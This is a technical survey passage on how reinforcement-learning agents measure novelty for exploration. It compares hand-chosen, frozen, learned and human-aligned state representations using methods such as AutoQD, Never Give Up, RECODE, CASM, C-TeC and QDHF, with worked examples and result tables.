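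The paper attributes the poor result to the size of the larger space and the lack of correlation between its features. Correlation may also explain why extra positions did little harm in the maze. A robot can't jump, so its position halfway through a run limits where it can finish, and a search for new routes will often find new endpoints. An enlarged descriptor also worked well in another of the paper's swarm experiments, so the number of features can't be the only cause.

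Even a descriptor as natural as position relies on questionable assumptions about distance. If the novelty score uses straight-line distance, two robots on opposite sides of a thin wall count as close, although getting from one to the other may take most of a run. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls choosing a descriptor the most challenging part of novelty search.

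### AutoQD and the case against chosen descriptors

Later methods, called *quality-diversity* algorithms, made task performance a goal again. They look for a collection of policies, or ways of choosing actions, that are good at a task and different from one another. A common version divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps the best policy found for each. These methods face much the same objection to choosing the descriptor by hand. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, point out that if the descriptor is an object's end position, the algorithm isn't rewarded for finding different ways of getting the object there.

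Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, make the same criticism and add that writing a descriptor takes more expertise as tasks get more complex. For walking robots, the usual choice is how often each foot touches the ground. Their method, AutoQD, starts instead from everything a policy does. It joins each state s and action a into one vector u = [s; a] and computes D *random Fourier features*:

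$$\phi(u) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\bigl[\cos(w_1^{\top}u+b_1),\dots,\cos(w_D^{\top}u+b_D)\bigr]$$

The weights w are random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/σ² in each coordinate, and the offsets b are random angles. A policy's embedding is the average of these features over its runs, with earlier steps weighted slightly more. The distance between two embeddings approximates a standard measure of how much the policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there.

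Unlike the random projection above, these features put a ceiling on large differences. For two individual vectors u and v,

$$\lVert\phi(u)-\phi(v)\rVert^2 \approx 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, a change of 10 in the screen becomes a distance of 1.41, and a change of 1 in the drawer becomes 0.89. The screen's advantage shrinks from tenfold to 1.6-fold but doesn't disappear, because opening the drawer in front of a new pattern adds almost nothing to a distance already at its maximum. The designer also still chooses σ, and differences much smaller than σ produce very little distance in the embedding.

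A grid over 100 features would need far too many cells, so AutoQD reduces the features to four dimensions. It does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the stored policies differ most, and it gives good policies more weight. AutoQD repeats the analysis five times during the search, so the final descriptor changes even though the random features stay fixed.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with a search on hand-chosen descriptors in six simulated robot tasks. They sorted each method's policies into a grid based on the hand-chosen descriptors and added up the performance of the best policy in each cell. AutoQD scored higher in all six tasks, by factors of 1.2 to 3.4, even though the other method had searched over the same descriptors that defined the grid.

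The number of cells each search had for storing solutions may be part of the explanation. Both searches used ten bins per descriptor, so AutoQD's four descriptors gave it 10,000 cells. The hand-chosen search, with one descriptor per foot, would have had only 10 cells for the one-legged Hopper and 100 for each two-footed robot. The table compares this limit with the average number of cells each method filled in the scoring grid, which must have been finer. PGA-ME is a different search algorithm that also used hand-chosen descriptors.

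| Task | Most policies the hand-chosen search could store | Filled by hand-chosen search | Filled by AutoQD | Filled by PGA-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10,000 | 918 | 2,046 | 185 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 94 | 238 | 368 |
| Hopper | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 464 | 1,325 | 571 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 91 | 157 | 320 |
| BipedalWalker | 100 | 89 | 332 | 241 |

In four tasks, the hand-chosen search had nearly run out of room, so its low score is weak evidence about the quality of its descriptors. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis themselves note that this kind of coverage favors larger collections. The results for Ant and Swimmer are better evidence for AutoQD, because the hand-chosen search still had plenty of room in those tasks. PGA-ME filled more cells than AutoQD in three of the six tasks, which suggests the search algorithm matters at least as much as how the descriptor was chosen.

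In Walker2d, AutoQD concentrated on foot movements and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. In HalfCheetah, it found many ways of sliding forward with small joint movements, but they were slow. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search settled early on stable, easily found behaviors, and that four dimensions could then represent only variations on them. Principal component analysis would encourage this because it derives its axes from differences among existing policies, so a kind of movement that no stored policy uses yet has no axis of its own.

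### Comparable rewards and permanent blind spots

With a fixed encoder, a stored embedding keeps the same meaning throughout training. A count of 25 still refers to the same set of situations, and a distance of 3 is still the same distance. This is no longer true if the encoder trains during the search. Grillotti and Cully's algorithm, like that of Tao and colleagues, has to recompute its stored values after each update, and policies that were far apart can end up close together. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) addresses the same concern in language models by measuring novelty against a frozen copy of the model to keep the target from drifting.

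The drawback of this consistency is that more experience cannot correct what an encoder misses, such as the position-only encoder's failure to register the drawer. A fixed grid can also fill up. In *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2025) used a quality-diversity algorithm to search for new synthesizer sounds. Descriptors computed automatically from audio features produced significantly more diversity than hand-chosen ones, and retraining them at intervals kept the search from stagnating.

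Burda and colleagues considered training an inverse dynamics or VAE encoder first and then freezing it, which might make the features both stable and useful. They noted, however, that an agent acting at random collects training frames mostly from near its starting point, so the encoder would learn little about the places the agent has yet to discover.

Public image collections avoid that problem but come with their own categories. Innovation Engines, an earlier kind of search for new images, used the labels of a network trained on ImageNet as descriptors. An image counted as new if the network assigned it to a category the search hadn't filled yet. Jónsson and colleagues object that this steers the search toward things the network can already recognize, and may miss anything that fits none of its categories. Encoders trained on captions similarly depend on what people wrote.

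The choice of frozen encoder makes a large difference, although the clearest recent comparison measures task success, not novelty reward. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) trained agents in one simulated house and tested them at three levels of change in its appearance. At the first level, an agent that learned its own encoder succeeded in 52% of attempts. The same learning algorithm reached 72% with frozen DINOv2 features, but at most 47% with frozen I-JEPA and at most 35% with frozen MAE, so a frozen pretrained encoder could also do worse than a learned one.

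An agent that fails because surfaces look different probably depends on features that changed with their appearance. If those features moved the embedding far enough, an agent exploring for novelty would also earn reward for finding a familiar room in new colors. The success rates don't show whether this would happen, because a policy may rely on a feature that barely affects distances. DINOv2 combined with TD-MPC2, a learning algorithm that plans ahead, gave the best results in the comparison, but its success rate also fell, from 99% in the training house to between 80% and 88% in the altered ones.

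## Representations learned while the agent explores

Unlike a frozen encoder, an encoder that keeps training on the agent's own frames can learn to detect a drawer it first missed, if the agent opens it often enough. However, the same novelty score can then mean different things at different points in training, and earlier scores affect which frames the encoder trains on because they determine what the agent is rewarded for exploring.

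### The loop between behavior and features

The agent's behavior determines which frames it collects. Those frames train the encoder, which determines which observations look new, and the novelty reward then changes the agent's behavior. Because of this feedback, small chance differences early in training can become large ones later.

Suppose two identical agents act at random in the room for 10,000 steps, and training needs about 20 examples before the embeddings of open and closed drawers move apart. By chance, one agent opens the drawer 50 times and the other 5 times. The first agent's encoder then distinguishes an open drawer from a closed one, so opening it earns novelty reward, and the agent may open it hundreds of times in the next 10,000 steps. The second agent's encoder does not distinguish them, so its next batch of frames contains about as few open drawers as the last one. Chance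 alone has led the two agents to treat different things as novel.

The number 20 is invented, and the real number depends on the training objective.

### How an update changes old scores

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, and the agent has visited cells 1 to 7 a hundred times each but has never visited cells 8 to 10. The encoder outputs the cell number, and the memory holds 100 visits at each of the values 1 to 7. Further training then changes the encoder to output the cell number minus 3. The new encoder loses no information and preserves every distance between cells.

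The novelty scores are now badly wrong. Cells 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings −2, −1 and 0, where the memory has no recorded visits, so the agent gets the first-visit reward of 1 for entering any of them. Cells 8, 9 and 10 have the embeddings 5, 6 and 7, where the memory has 100 recorded visits each, so the reward for entering any of them is 1/√101, or about 0.10. The reward therefore steers the agent back to the start of the corridor and away from the part it has never seen.

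Real updates change the embeddings in more complicated ways than this shift, but training often does nothing to prevent such changes. The network that takes the embeddings as input during training learns at the same time as the encoder, so it can adapt to a shift or rotation without losing accuracy.

Methods that keep their memory in a network's weights have the same problem. Saade and colleagues ran random network distillation on inverse dynamics features while the encoder was still training. The agent failed to solve Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, an Atari game in which the player searches a jungle of many screens for treasure. Saade and colleagues suggest that a large error could mean either a new state or a familiar one whose embedding had moved, and the agent could not tell which. The same method seemed to do better with an encoder they had trained beforehand.

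### Inverse dynamics in Never Give Up

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) introduced one of the best-known agents that measure novelty on features learned during exploration. The agent's encoder learns inverse dynamics features by training with a small classifier that predicts the agent's action from the embeddings of two consecutive frames.

Within an episode, the agent stores every embedding and computes

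$$r_{episode} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(\phi(x), z_i)} + c}, \qquad K(\phi(x), z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{d^2/d_m^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The sum runs over the nearest stored embeddings z_i. Here d is the distance from φ(x) to a stored embedding z, d_m² is a running average of squared distances to neighbors, and c and ε are small constants. An exact repeat adds 1 to the sum. With ε = 0.001, a stored embedding at the typical distance adds only about 0.001, so the sum is roughly the number of near-duplicates.

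This episode reward resets at the end of each episode. The agent multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 5, computed by random network distillation on the raw frames, so that places familiar from earlier episodes earn less than new ones. The agent therefore uses two representations, and only the one behind the episode reward filters out what the agent can't affect.

The clearest test of the learned features was the Random Disco Maze, in which every piece of wall changed color at random at each step. Each episode used a new 21 × 21 maze and ended if the agent touched a wall, and there was no task reward. With inverse dynamics features, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then walk back, often dozens of steps, to an unexplored one.

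When a random, untrained encoder replaced the learned one, the agent learned only to avoid the walls, because hitting one would have killed it and ended the color changes. It could step back and forth between two cells and still get a new embedding each time, since the colors kept changing. An agent that used only random network distillation did no better.

The unfiltered factor can also lower scores in ordinary games. When Saade and colleagues added a panel of white noise to every frame of Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up's score fell considerably, and they attribute the drop to that factor. Their method, RECODE, used only the inverse dynamics features and kept roughly the same average score, though its scores varied more between runs.

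In Pitfall!, which shows a running timer on the screen, a version of Never Give Up scored 15,200 without the factor and 9,400 with it. Those scores are averages of only three runs, which varied widely. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the factor raised the score from 3,000 to 8,700.

### What the inverse dynamics features contained

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested whether linear models could predict the player's position and the current room in Montezuma's Revenge from the learned embedding. Training these models did not change the encoder.

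The position error settled at about 12 units, less than a tenth of the screen's range, and did not rise when the agent found new rooms. That makes sense, because a change in position is the best clue to which way the player moved. Predicting the action does not require knowing the room, but the linear model still identified the room almost 80% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance. Its room errors jumped at times during training as the problem became harder.

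An embedding can encode which room the player is in and still change only slightly when the player changes rooms. It may also give too little weight to the number of keys the player holds. A player collects a key by touching it, so the key count adds little to a guess about the last joystick movement. To see how the agent would behave if the key count mattered, the researchers replaced the learned features with the position, room, level and number of keys, taken directly from the game's memory. They also kept the agent's memory for three episodes before emptying it.

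The agent then used its keys on a different combination of doors in each of the three episodes. Its average score rose from 14,660 in the first episode to 34,040 in the third, and it regularly reached the second level. With the learned features, it did not try different combinations. The researchers presume the learned features represented keys too weakly for the agent to treat holding different numbers of keys as different situations.

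An agent with these features pursues changes it can cause within one step, above all changes in its own position. It gets little reward for consequences that appear later. If pulling the drawer turned on a light ten steps afterward, no pair of consecutive frames would show both the pull and the light coming on.

Position and survival are enough for something like competent play in some games. Without any task reward, the agent scored 383 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for a human player. In Pong, it lost by an average of 8 points.

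### When inverse dynamics merges different states

Inverse dynamics features have another gap besides delayed effects. Even when perfectly trained, they can merge two states that the agent controls completely, as Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022) show in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. The following small world has the same structure as their example.

| Where the agent is | What it does | Where it ends up |
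|---|---|---|
| Hall | Goes left | Room A |
| Hall | Goes right | Room B |
| Hall | Anything else | Dead end |
| Room A | Goes left | Cellar A |
| Room B | Goes right | Cellar B |
| Room A or B | Anything else | Dead end |

The encoder has to separate Room A from Room B. The agent enters both directly from the hall, so if they had the same embedding, the classifier couldn't determine whether the agent had gone left or right.

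The two cellars are different, because no single place leads to both. Suppose the encoder gives them the same embedding, "cellar". The classifier can still use the earlier frame to identify the action, since Room A followed by "cellar" means the agent went left, and Room B followed by "cellar" means it went right. Merging the cellars therefore doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Efroni and colleagues consider an algorithm that explores by finding one reliable plan for reaching each embedding. Because Cellar A and Cellar B share the embedding "cellar", the algorithm learns to reach only one of them. An agent with a count-based reward would have a similar problem, because its first visit to Cellar B would earn no more than another visit to Cellar A. Anything beyond Cellar B would then be harder to find.

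The proof shows only that training permits the merger. The features in Never Give Up represented the room fairly well, although predicting the action didn't require it. Later experience can also force the embedding to separate the cellars. If going up from Cellar A and going down from Cellar B both led to the same attic, the classifier could reliably predict the action only if the embedding distinguished the two cellars. But this helps only after the agent has gone past both cellars, and the merger makes that less likely.

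The merger did happen in experiments. Efroni and colleagues built longer versions of this world, with 10 actions and between 5 and 40 steps, in which the agent had to find the correct action at every step. A method that explored with inverse dynamics features failed to solve any of them within 500,000 episodes. In a short version, they found that the method's encoder had trouble separating the two states that correspond to the cellars.

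Predictive Path Elimination (PPE) fixes this by predicting the whole sequence of actions that led to a frame. "Left, left" leads only to Cellar A and "right, right" only to Cellar B, so the encoder has to separate the two cellars. PPE solved the task at every length tested.

PPE is guaranteed to find a way to reach every state the agent can control. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly as S²A²H, where S is the number of controllable states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode, and doesn't depend on the number of states in the uncontrollable background. The guarantee requires a finite number of controllable states, almost no randomness in how actions change them, frames that reveal the current state, and a sufficiently flexible classifier. PPE must also collect its data with action sequences fixed in advance, because an agent that reacts to what it sees could let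 the background influence its actions.

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, similarly summarize the theory as showing that multi-step inverse dynamics can provably recover what matters for control in finite settings, under certain assumptions. They note that these results don't cover their own method, which predicts single actions in a continuous world. Never Give Up also predicts single actions, so the guarantees don't cover it either.

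The method of Ivashkov and colleagues has no guarantee of working, but it did work in simple tests on images of moving dots. They trained an encoder to support both inverse dynamics and prediction of the next embedding. With one dot that the actions could move in any direction, almost all the variation in the 64-dimensional embedding lay along two directions, and a square grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid in the embedding. When they added a second dot that moved by itself, the encoder left it out of the embedding.

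A nearest-neighbor reward on such features would score equal movements as about equally new. But the features were trained on positions sampled across the whole canvas, which an exploring agent doesn't have at the start. The experiment therefore doesn't test the feedback loop that makes learned features risky, in which the features influence where the agent explores and that exploration supplies their training data.

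### Predicting actions from masked histories

Single-step action prediction can also be too easy. In a first-person 3D environment, how one nearby object shifts between two frames can reveal which way the agent turned. An encoder can learn to detect such shifts without learning where the agent is.

Saade and colleagues made the task harder with a method called Coupled Action-State Masking (CASM). It takes a sequence of the agent's frame embeddings and the actions that followed them, and hides either the embedding or the action at each step. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes what remains in order and fills in the missing embeddings, and a classifier predicts the actions from the result. The transformer has to combine information from different moments to fill a gap, so each embedding is more useful if it captures things like the agent's position or its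 direction from a landmark.

The novelty score still uses the embedding of a single frame. If it used the transformer's output, the embedding would also encode the agent's history, and the same place could look new whenever the agent arrived by a new route.

The test of CASM used DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks in which an agent has to use objects in the right order to reach a large apple. The shapes, colors and positions of the objects change in every episode. The table gives average scores over three runs for two exploration methods, each with plain action prediction and with CASM.

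| Task | Human | Never Give Up, plain | Never Give Up, CASM | RECODE, plain | RECODE, CASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 7.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 0.00 | 4.15 | 12.41 | 12.86 |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 3.33 | 9.76 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 4.06 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.72 |
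| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With RECODE, nearly all of CASM's advantage comes from Throw Across and Push Blocks. Saade and colleagues write that their agent beat humans on six tasks, including Push Blocks. Its Push Blocks average of 4.06 is less than half the human score, so these figures support only five.

Switching from Never Give Up to RECODE made a bigger difference than switching encoders. With plain action prediction, the switch raised the number of tasks above human level from none to four, and changing the encoder to CASM added one more. But the switch also changed the representation used for long-term novelty, which Never Give Up measures on raw frames. In tasks where objects change color every episode, raw frames may keep looking new long after the agent has learned everything useful about the objects.

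A version without masking, which always received both the embedding and the action, did better than plain action prediction, so the longer history helped by itself. However, this version couldn't solve Push Blocks. Its training error was much lower than with masking, which suggests that the task had become too easy to require better features.

CASM still trains the encoder by predicting actions, so its features should still exclude a screen that changes by itself. Compared with plain action prediction, it gives an agent more reason to seek new places and arrangements, and less reason to seek new small movements of nearby objects. This made no difference on Remember Sensor and Wall Sensor Stack.

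### Features that predict what comes later

C-TeC, the method of Mohamed and colleagues, learns its features from how states are related in time instead of from actions. One encoder, φ, embeds the current state s and action a, and another, ψ, embeds a later state from the same episode, which usually comes soon after s but can come much later. Training moves the two embeddings in each pair closer together and pushes φ(s, a) away from the embeddings of later states in other pairs. The features therefore keep information that helps match a later state to the state and action that came before it, such as the agent's location or a drawer that stays open.

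The reward is the distance between the two embeddings:

$$r_{int} = \lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s_{later}) \rVert$$

It is large when the features make the actual future look unlikely. To see what this encourages, suppose the features are perfect, and let p(s′) be the share of later states in past experience that are s′. Up to scaling, the average reward is then

$$H(S_{later} \mid s,a) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(S_{later})]$$

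The entropy term favors actions that could lead to many different futures. An action that leads with equal probability to three equally common places scores log 3 (about 1.1) higher than an action that always leads to one of them.

The other term favors futures that are already familiar. Suppose the drawer is open in 1% of past frames and, once opened, stays open for the rest of the episode. Each frame after the agent opens it then contributes log 0.01, or about −4.6, whereas each frame with the drawer closed contributes log 0.99, or about −0.01. The agent would therefore have a reason to leave the drawer closed even if its encoder represented the drawer perfectly.

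Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the reward favors states the agent has visited but that are far away in time over states it has never visited. The agent can still reach new states by chance when it takes less predictable routes, and those states then count as past experience and become less rare.

Imperfect features also help, because an encoder that has seen few open drawers is bad at predicting what follows one, which raises the distance and so the reward. This error seems important to the method's success, because the method no longer worked reliably when Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders with one network that scored state, action and future together.

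C-TeC was tested without task rewards on a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid in mazes, a robot arm that could move a cube between bins, and Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. In the mazes and with the arm, it reached more distinct positions than random network distillation, Pathak and colleagues' method, and Liu and Abbeel's method. In Craftax-Classic, it unlocked more achievements than the other exploration methods tested. With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall, which it did not learn with any of the other methods.

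C-TeC's results were closer to those of ETD, an earlier method that learns how many steps apart states are and rewards the agent for being far from every state it has seen in the episode. The two methods did about equally well with the four-legged robot. C-TeC did better with the humanoid and much better in Crafter, the game on which Craftax-Classic is based, while ETD did better with the arm. Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings of C-TeC and reported the best one overall, but used ETD's published settings, which gives C-TeC some advantage. They leave camera images and partially visible environments to future work.

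An agent with this reward pursues situations that could lead to many futures, or whose futures it can't yet predict. It largely ignores noise that is redrawn at every step. It may also neglect a new dead end, because the future of a dead end is easy to predict once the encoder has seen a few examples.

### Ways to keep scores comparable

Never Give Up handles changes in the encoder mostly by emptying its memory once per episode, when it also refreshes the copy of the encoder that supplies its embeddings. Every distance the agent measures should therefore be between embeddings from the same version of the encoder. But the agent then needs another way to remember earlier episodes, and the random network it uses for this depends on the raw frames.

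RECODE keeps one memory across thousands of episodes, so it adjusts its distance threshold to the typical distance between embeddings. This compensates when the encoder stretches its output, but not when it moves a familiar cell to a new location. A point in memory could then keep a high count even though no frame produces embeddings near it anymore.

RECODE therefore lets its counts decay. In the Atari experiments, it multiplied every count by 0.999 at each step, so a count that wasn't renewed halved in about 700 steps. To make room for a new point, RECODE is most likely to remove points with low counts. A decayed point still counts as one visit until it is removed, and many points stay in memory for a long time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most common age was about 2 million steps, or hundreds of episodes.

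Counts decay both for points that have become meaningless and for real places the agent hasn't visited lately, so a familiar place can start to look new again. This may help if the agent left the place half explored, but it can also send the agent back to places with nothing left to find.

Tao and colleagues, like Grillotti and Cully, avoid this confusion by recomputing the stored embeddings after every update. In the corridor, re-encoding the old frames would move the recorded visits together with the cells, and all the scores would stay correct. But the agent has to keep the original frames, and an Atari frame takes thousands of numbers, while an embedding may take only 32. RECODE would have to be redesigned to do this, because each of its points is a running average of many embeddings and doesn't correspond to any one frame.

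Freezing the encoder stops the drift. Saade and colleagues froze an encoder after 400 million frames of training and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did about as well without decay as with it. With an encoder that was still training, turning decay off lowered scores considerably, especially in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. This is good evidence that decay compensates for changes in the encoder rather than for some other weakness of the memory.

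The new agent also scored much higher than the original agent had when the snapshot was taken, so the frozen features seem to have worked in parts of the games that the original agent had not yet mastered. This is evidence against the idea that an encoder can detect only what its early training data contained.

But 400 million frames is a long training period, and game scores don't reveal distinctions that both agents missed. Efroni and colleagues warn that merging even one pair of states can make an algorithm avoid one of them at the next step, while splitting a state in two only adds unnecessary work. In a small grid world with colored shapes drifting across the image, PPE needed 200,000 episodes per time step to avoid wrong mergers entirely. To measure how much early experience matters, one could give identical agents different early data, as in the example of the two agents and the drawer,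 and compare what their encoders can distinguish much later.

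## Representations aligned with a task or with human judgement

A television with a channel button can still count as novel under both inverse dynamics and temporal features, because neither training objective contains information about what a person wants from the agent. An *aligned representation* includes such information, which can come from a task's reward, from people's judgements of which things are alike, or from the words people use to describe what they see.

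### Novelty in the features that predict value

Sasikumar gives a restaurant example to argue for using reward. Alice likes to try new places, and her novelty measure treats two restaurants as similar if they are close together. It recommends a Chinese restaurant in a suburb she has never visited, even though she has eaten at many Chinese restaurants. If the measure compared cuisines and star ratings instead, it would recommend restaurants that were new in ways that affect her meal.

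An earlier agent had the same trouble in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player must jump on every cube of a structure without falling off. The second level has the same objective and layout as the first but very different colors. The agent's embedding was sensitive to color, so every state in the new level earned a high novelty reward, and the agent scored lower than one that explored with random actions.

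In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. A simple estimate is a weighted sum of the state's features φ(x), with learned weights. In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin and colleagues (2017) propose measuring novelty on the same features. They argue that the features must be relevant to the task, because otherwise they would not give a good estimate of value, and that two states should count as similar only if they share these features.

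Their method estimates how probable a feature vector is by treating the features as independent:

$$\rho(\phi) = \prod_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i(\phi_i)$$

Here ρᵢ is the smoothed share of past frames in which feature i had its current value. If the agent has seen (0, 1, 0) three times, then (1, 1, 0) has a probability of about 0.1 and (1, 0, 1) about 0.002. Neither has occurred before, but the second has less in common with past experience. The method then uses Bellemare and colleagues' formula to convert the probability into a pseudo-count, and gives the agent a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of that count.

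The independence assumption can make new combinations of familiar features seem less novel than they are. Suppose an agent has held a key in 50 of 100 past frames and stood at a locked door in the other 50, but has never stood at the door with the key. Without smoothing, the product of the two feature probabilities is 1/4, which gives this combination a pseudo-count of about 37. The agent therefore receives a bonus of about 0.16 the first time it brings the key to the door, when the bonus for a first visit should be 1.

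Martin and colleagues tested the bonus on five Atari games where exploration is hard. The comparison agent used the same features and learning algorithm but explored by occasionally taking random actions.

| Game | Score with random exploration | Score with the novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 399.5 | 2,745.4 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 1,169.2 |
| Frostbite | 1,394.3 | 2,770.1 |
| Q\*bert | 3,895.3 | 4,111.8 |
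| Freeway | 29.9 | 0.0 |

The first two rows show averages over five training runs, and the others over only two. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, the agent stood still and collected bonuses for new arrangements of traffic. When Martin and colleagues reduced the weight of the bonus from 0.05 to 0.035, the agent learned to play better than the comparison agent.

They blame the many features in Freeway that are irrelevant to the best way to play. The feature set was supposed to exclude these, but other researchers had designed it by hand for Atari games in general, so it had to cover anything that might matter in any of them. Only the learned weights reflect what matters in a particular game. The bonus ignores those weights, so a feature with a weight of zero counts toward novelty as much as one that determines the score.

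### Before the first reward

One could also use the weights, or train an encoder to predict only value. But until the agent finds a reward, the correct estimate of value is zero everywhere. An encoder can produce that estimate by giving every state the same embedding, in which case no state counts as novel. In the room, suppose the only reward is for taking a key out of the drawer. Predicting value would not require the encoder to represent the drawer until the agent had opened it and found the key, which is what the novelty reward was supposed to help the agent do.

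The Atari results don't resolve this objection, because the features already existed when training began. In Venture, for example, the comparison agent scored nothing, so rewards must be very hard to find by chance. The agent with the novelty bonus found them using features that no reward in Venture had shaped. This is good evidence that the hand-designed features suited exploration, but not that an encoder can learn from value what to represent.

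A learned value encoder might not collapse completely, because Martin and colleagues train their value estimate on the task reward plus the novelty bonus. A network trained on that total would have bonuses to predict from the start. In the room with the button, most of the bonuses come from the screen, so the network would learn to represent the screen and then measure novelty on it. If there is never any task reward, value features can contain only information that helps predict the bonuses.

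The restaurant example also assumes the answer, because Alice already knows that cuisine affects how much she enjoys a meal and that the suburb doesn't. Somebody who had never eaten out would have to learn this by trying restaurants that differ in both.

Even after an agent finds one reward, the features that predict it may leave out differences that lead to a larger reward elsewhere.

### A space built from questions

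If a task provides feedback at every step, an encoder can learn from it long before the agent earns any reward. In *Being curious about the answers to questions*, Guttenberg, Biehl and colleagues (2018) train the embedding to help answer a set of questions chosen by a designer.

Their network keeps a memory of past steps. It embeds the state and action of each step as a vector kᵢ, called a key, and stores what happened next separately. It embeds a question as a vector q in the same space and gives each memory the weight

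$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\alpha\lVert k_i - q\rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha\lVert k_j - q\rVert}}$$

where α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The network averages the stored outcomes with these weights and computes its answer from the average. To answer well, it has to place each question near the memories that help with it. Distance in this space therefore reflects relevance to the chosen questions.

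A memory far from all the others would help with questions that the agent cannot yet answer. The keys depend only on states and actions, so the agent can compute a memory's key before it acts. It considers 50 random actions and takes the one whose key would be furthest from its nearest neighbor.

Guttenberg and colleagues tested this in two-dimensional floor plans made of overlapping rectangles. The question was always whether a move in a given direction from a given place would hit a wall. They trained the network on 1,000 random walks of 1,000 steps each, in different floor plans, and then put the agent in 15 new floor plans. In about 1,900 steps, it covered as much ground as an agent acting at random covered in 5,000.

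This shows that the agent can use the space to find new places, but not that the questions filter out distractions. The agent received only its coordinates and whether it had hit something, so there was little to filter. Guttenberg and colleagues say they did not expect the learned space to differ much from one that used all the inputs. The agent also looked only one step ahead, so it couldn't plan a route to a distant unexplored area.

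Their other experiment used a number-guessing game, in which the agent learns after each guess whether it was too high, too low or correct. The agent guessed where the network placed the most weight for the question it was trying to answer, instead of seeking novelty in general. For the first ten guesses, it was more likely to have found the number than a player choosing at random among the numbers still possible. It lost this advantage when guided by a version of the network that predicted the answer better, so a network that answers a question well from existing evidence is not necessarily a good guide to which evidence to collect next.

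In the room example, a designer could ask whether the agent will hit a wall, which would produce a space of positions. Asking what is inside the furniture would instead produce a space that separates open drawers from closed ones, but the designer has to think of that question, and some of the training data has to contain the answer.

### Learning a distance from comparisons

People often can't list the features that make things different, but they can say which of two things is more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use such judgements to learn the descriptor for a quality-diversity search. Their method, QDHF, computes a list of features for each solution and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a short vector z. A rater sees three solutions and chooses whether the second or the third is more like the first. If the rater chooses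 the second, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\bigr)$$

where D is a distance and m a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero when the second solution is closer to the first than the third is by at least m.

Suppose the first frame shows the room with the drawer closed, the second shows a different pattern on the screen, and the third shows the drawer open. The rater says the second is more like the first. If changing the pattern moves the embedding by 10 and opening the drawer moves it by 1, then with m = 1 the loss is 1 + 10 − 1 = 10. Training reduces the loss by shrinking the screen's effect on the embedding and increasing the drawer's. A few such judgements can correct an overweighted feature without anyone naming it.

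Human judgements also help with the problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised. When a rater compares two differences, the answer is direct evidence of which one is larger, at least to that rater, and visit data alone cannot provide such evidence.

QDHF collects judgements during the search, because the random solutions it starts with are poor examples of what it will find later. It updates the matrix at the start and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the search, using a quarter of the judgements each time.

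Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on a simulated robot arm with ten joints and a robot in a maze. A program, not people, answered the questions by comparing true end positions, 1,000 times for the arm and 200 times for the maze. They compared QDHF with AURORA, Grillotti and Cully's method, which learns a descriptor by compressing the data without feedback. The table shows the percentage of end positions covered, first by every solution the search produced and then by only those it kept in its final collection. For AURORA, the table gives the best of four versions in each column.

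| Descriptor | Arm: all found | Arm: kept | Maze: all found | Maze: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 63.2 | 20.3 | 46.7 | 23.7 |
| QDHF, all judgements at the start | 62.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 24.4 |
| QDHF | 77.3 | 59.9 | 51.3 | 27.2 |
| True end position | 79.5 | 79.5 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

The judgements clearly helped for the arm, and collecting them during the search helped more than collecting them all at the start. In the maze, the search with QDHF reached nearly as many positions as the search with the true descriptor, but kept only about half of them. The learned descriptor apparently gave many different end positions similar embeddings, so those positions competed for the same cells of the collection.

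The descriptor for the maze may have been trained on too few judgements. For the arm, the matrix turns 20 features into 2 numbers, so its 40 entries are learned from 1,000 judgements. In the maze, the features are the robot's positions throughout an episode of 250 steps. If they include every step, the matrix has about 1,000 entries, learned from 200 judgements. Successive positions are closely related, which makes the task easier than one would expect from these numbers, but the descriptor also has to learn that only the last position counts.

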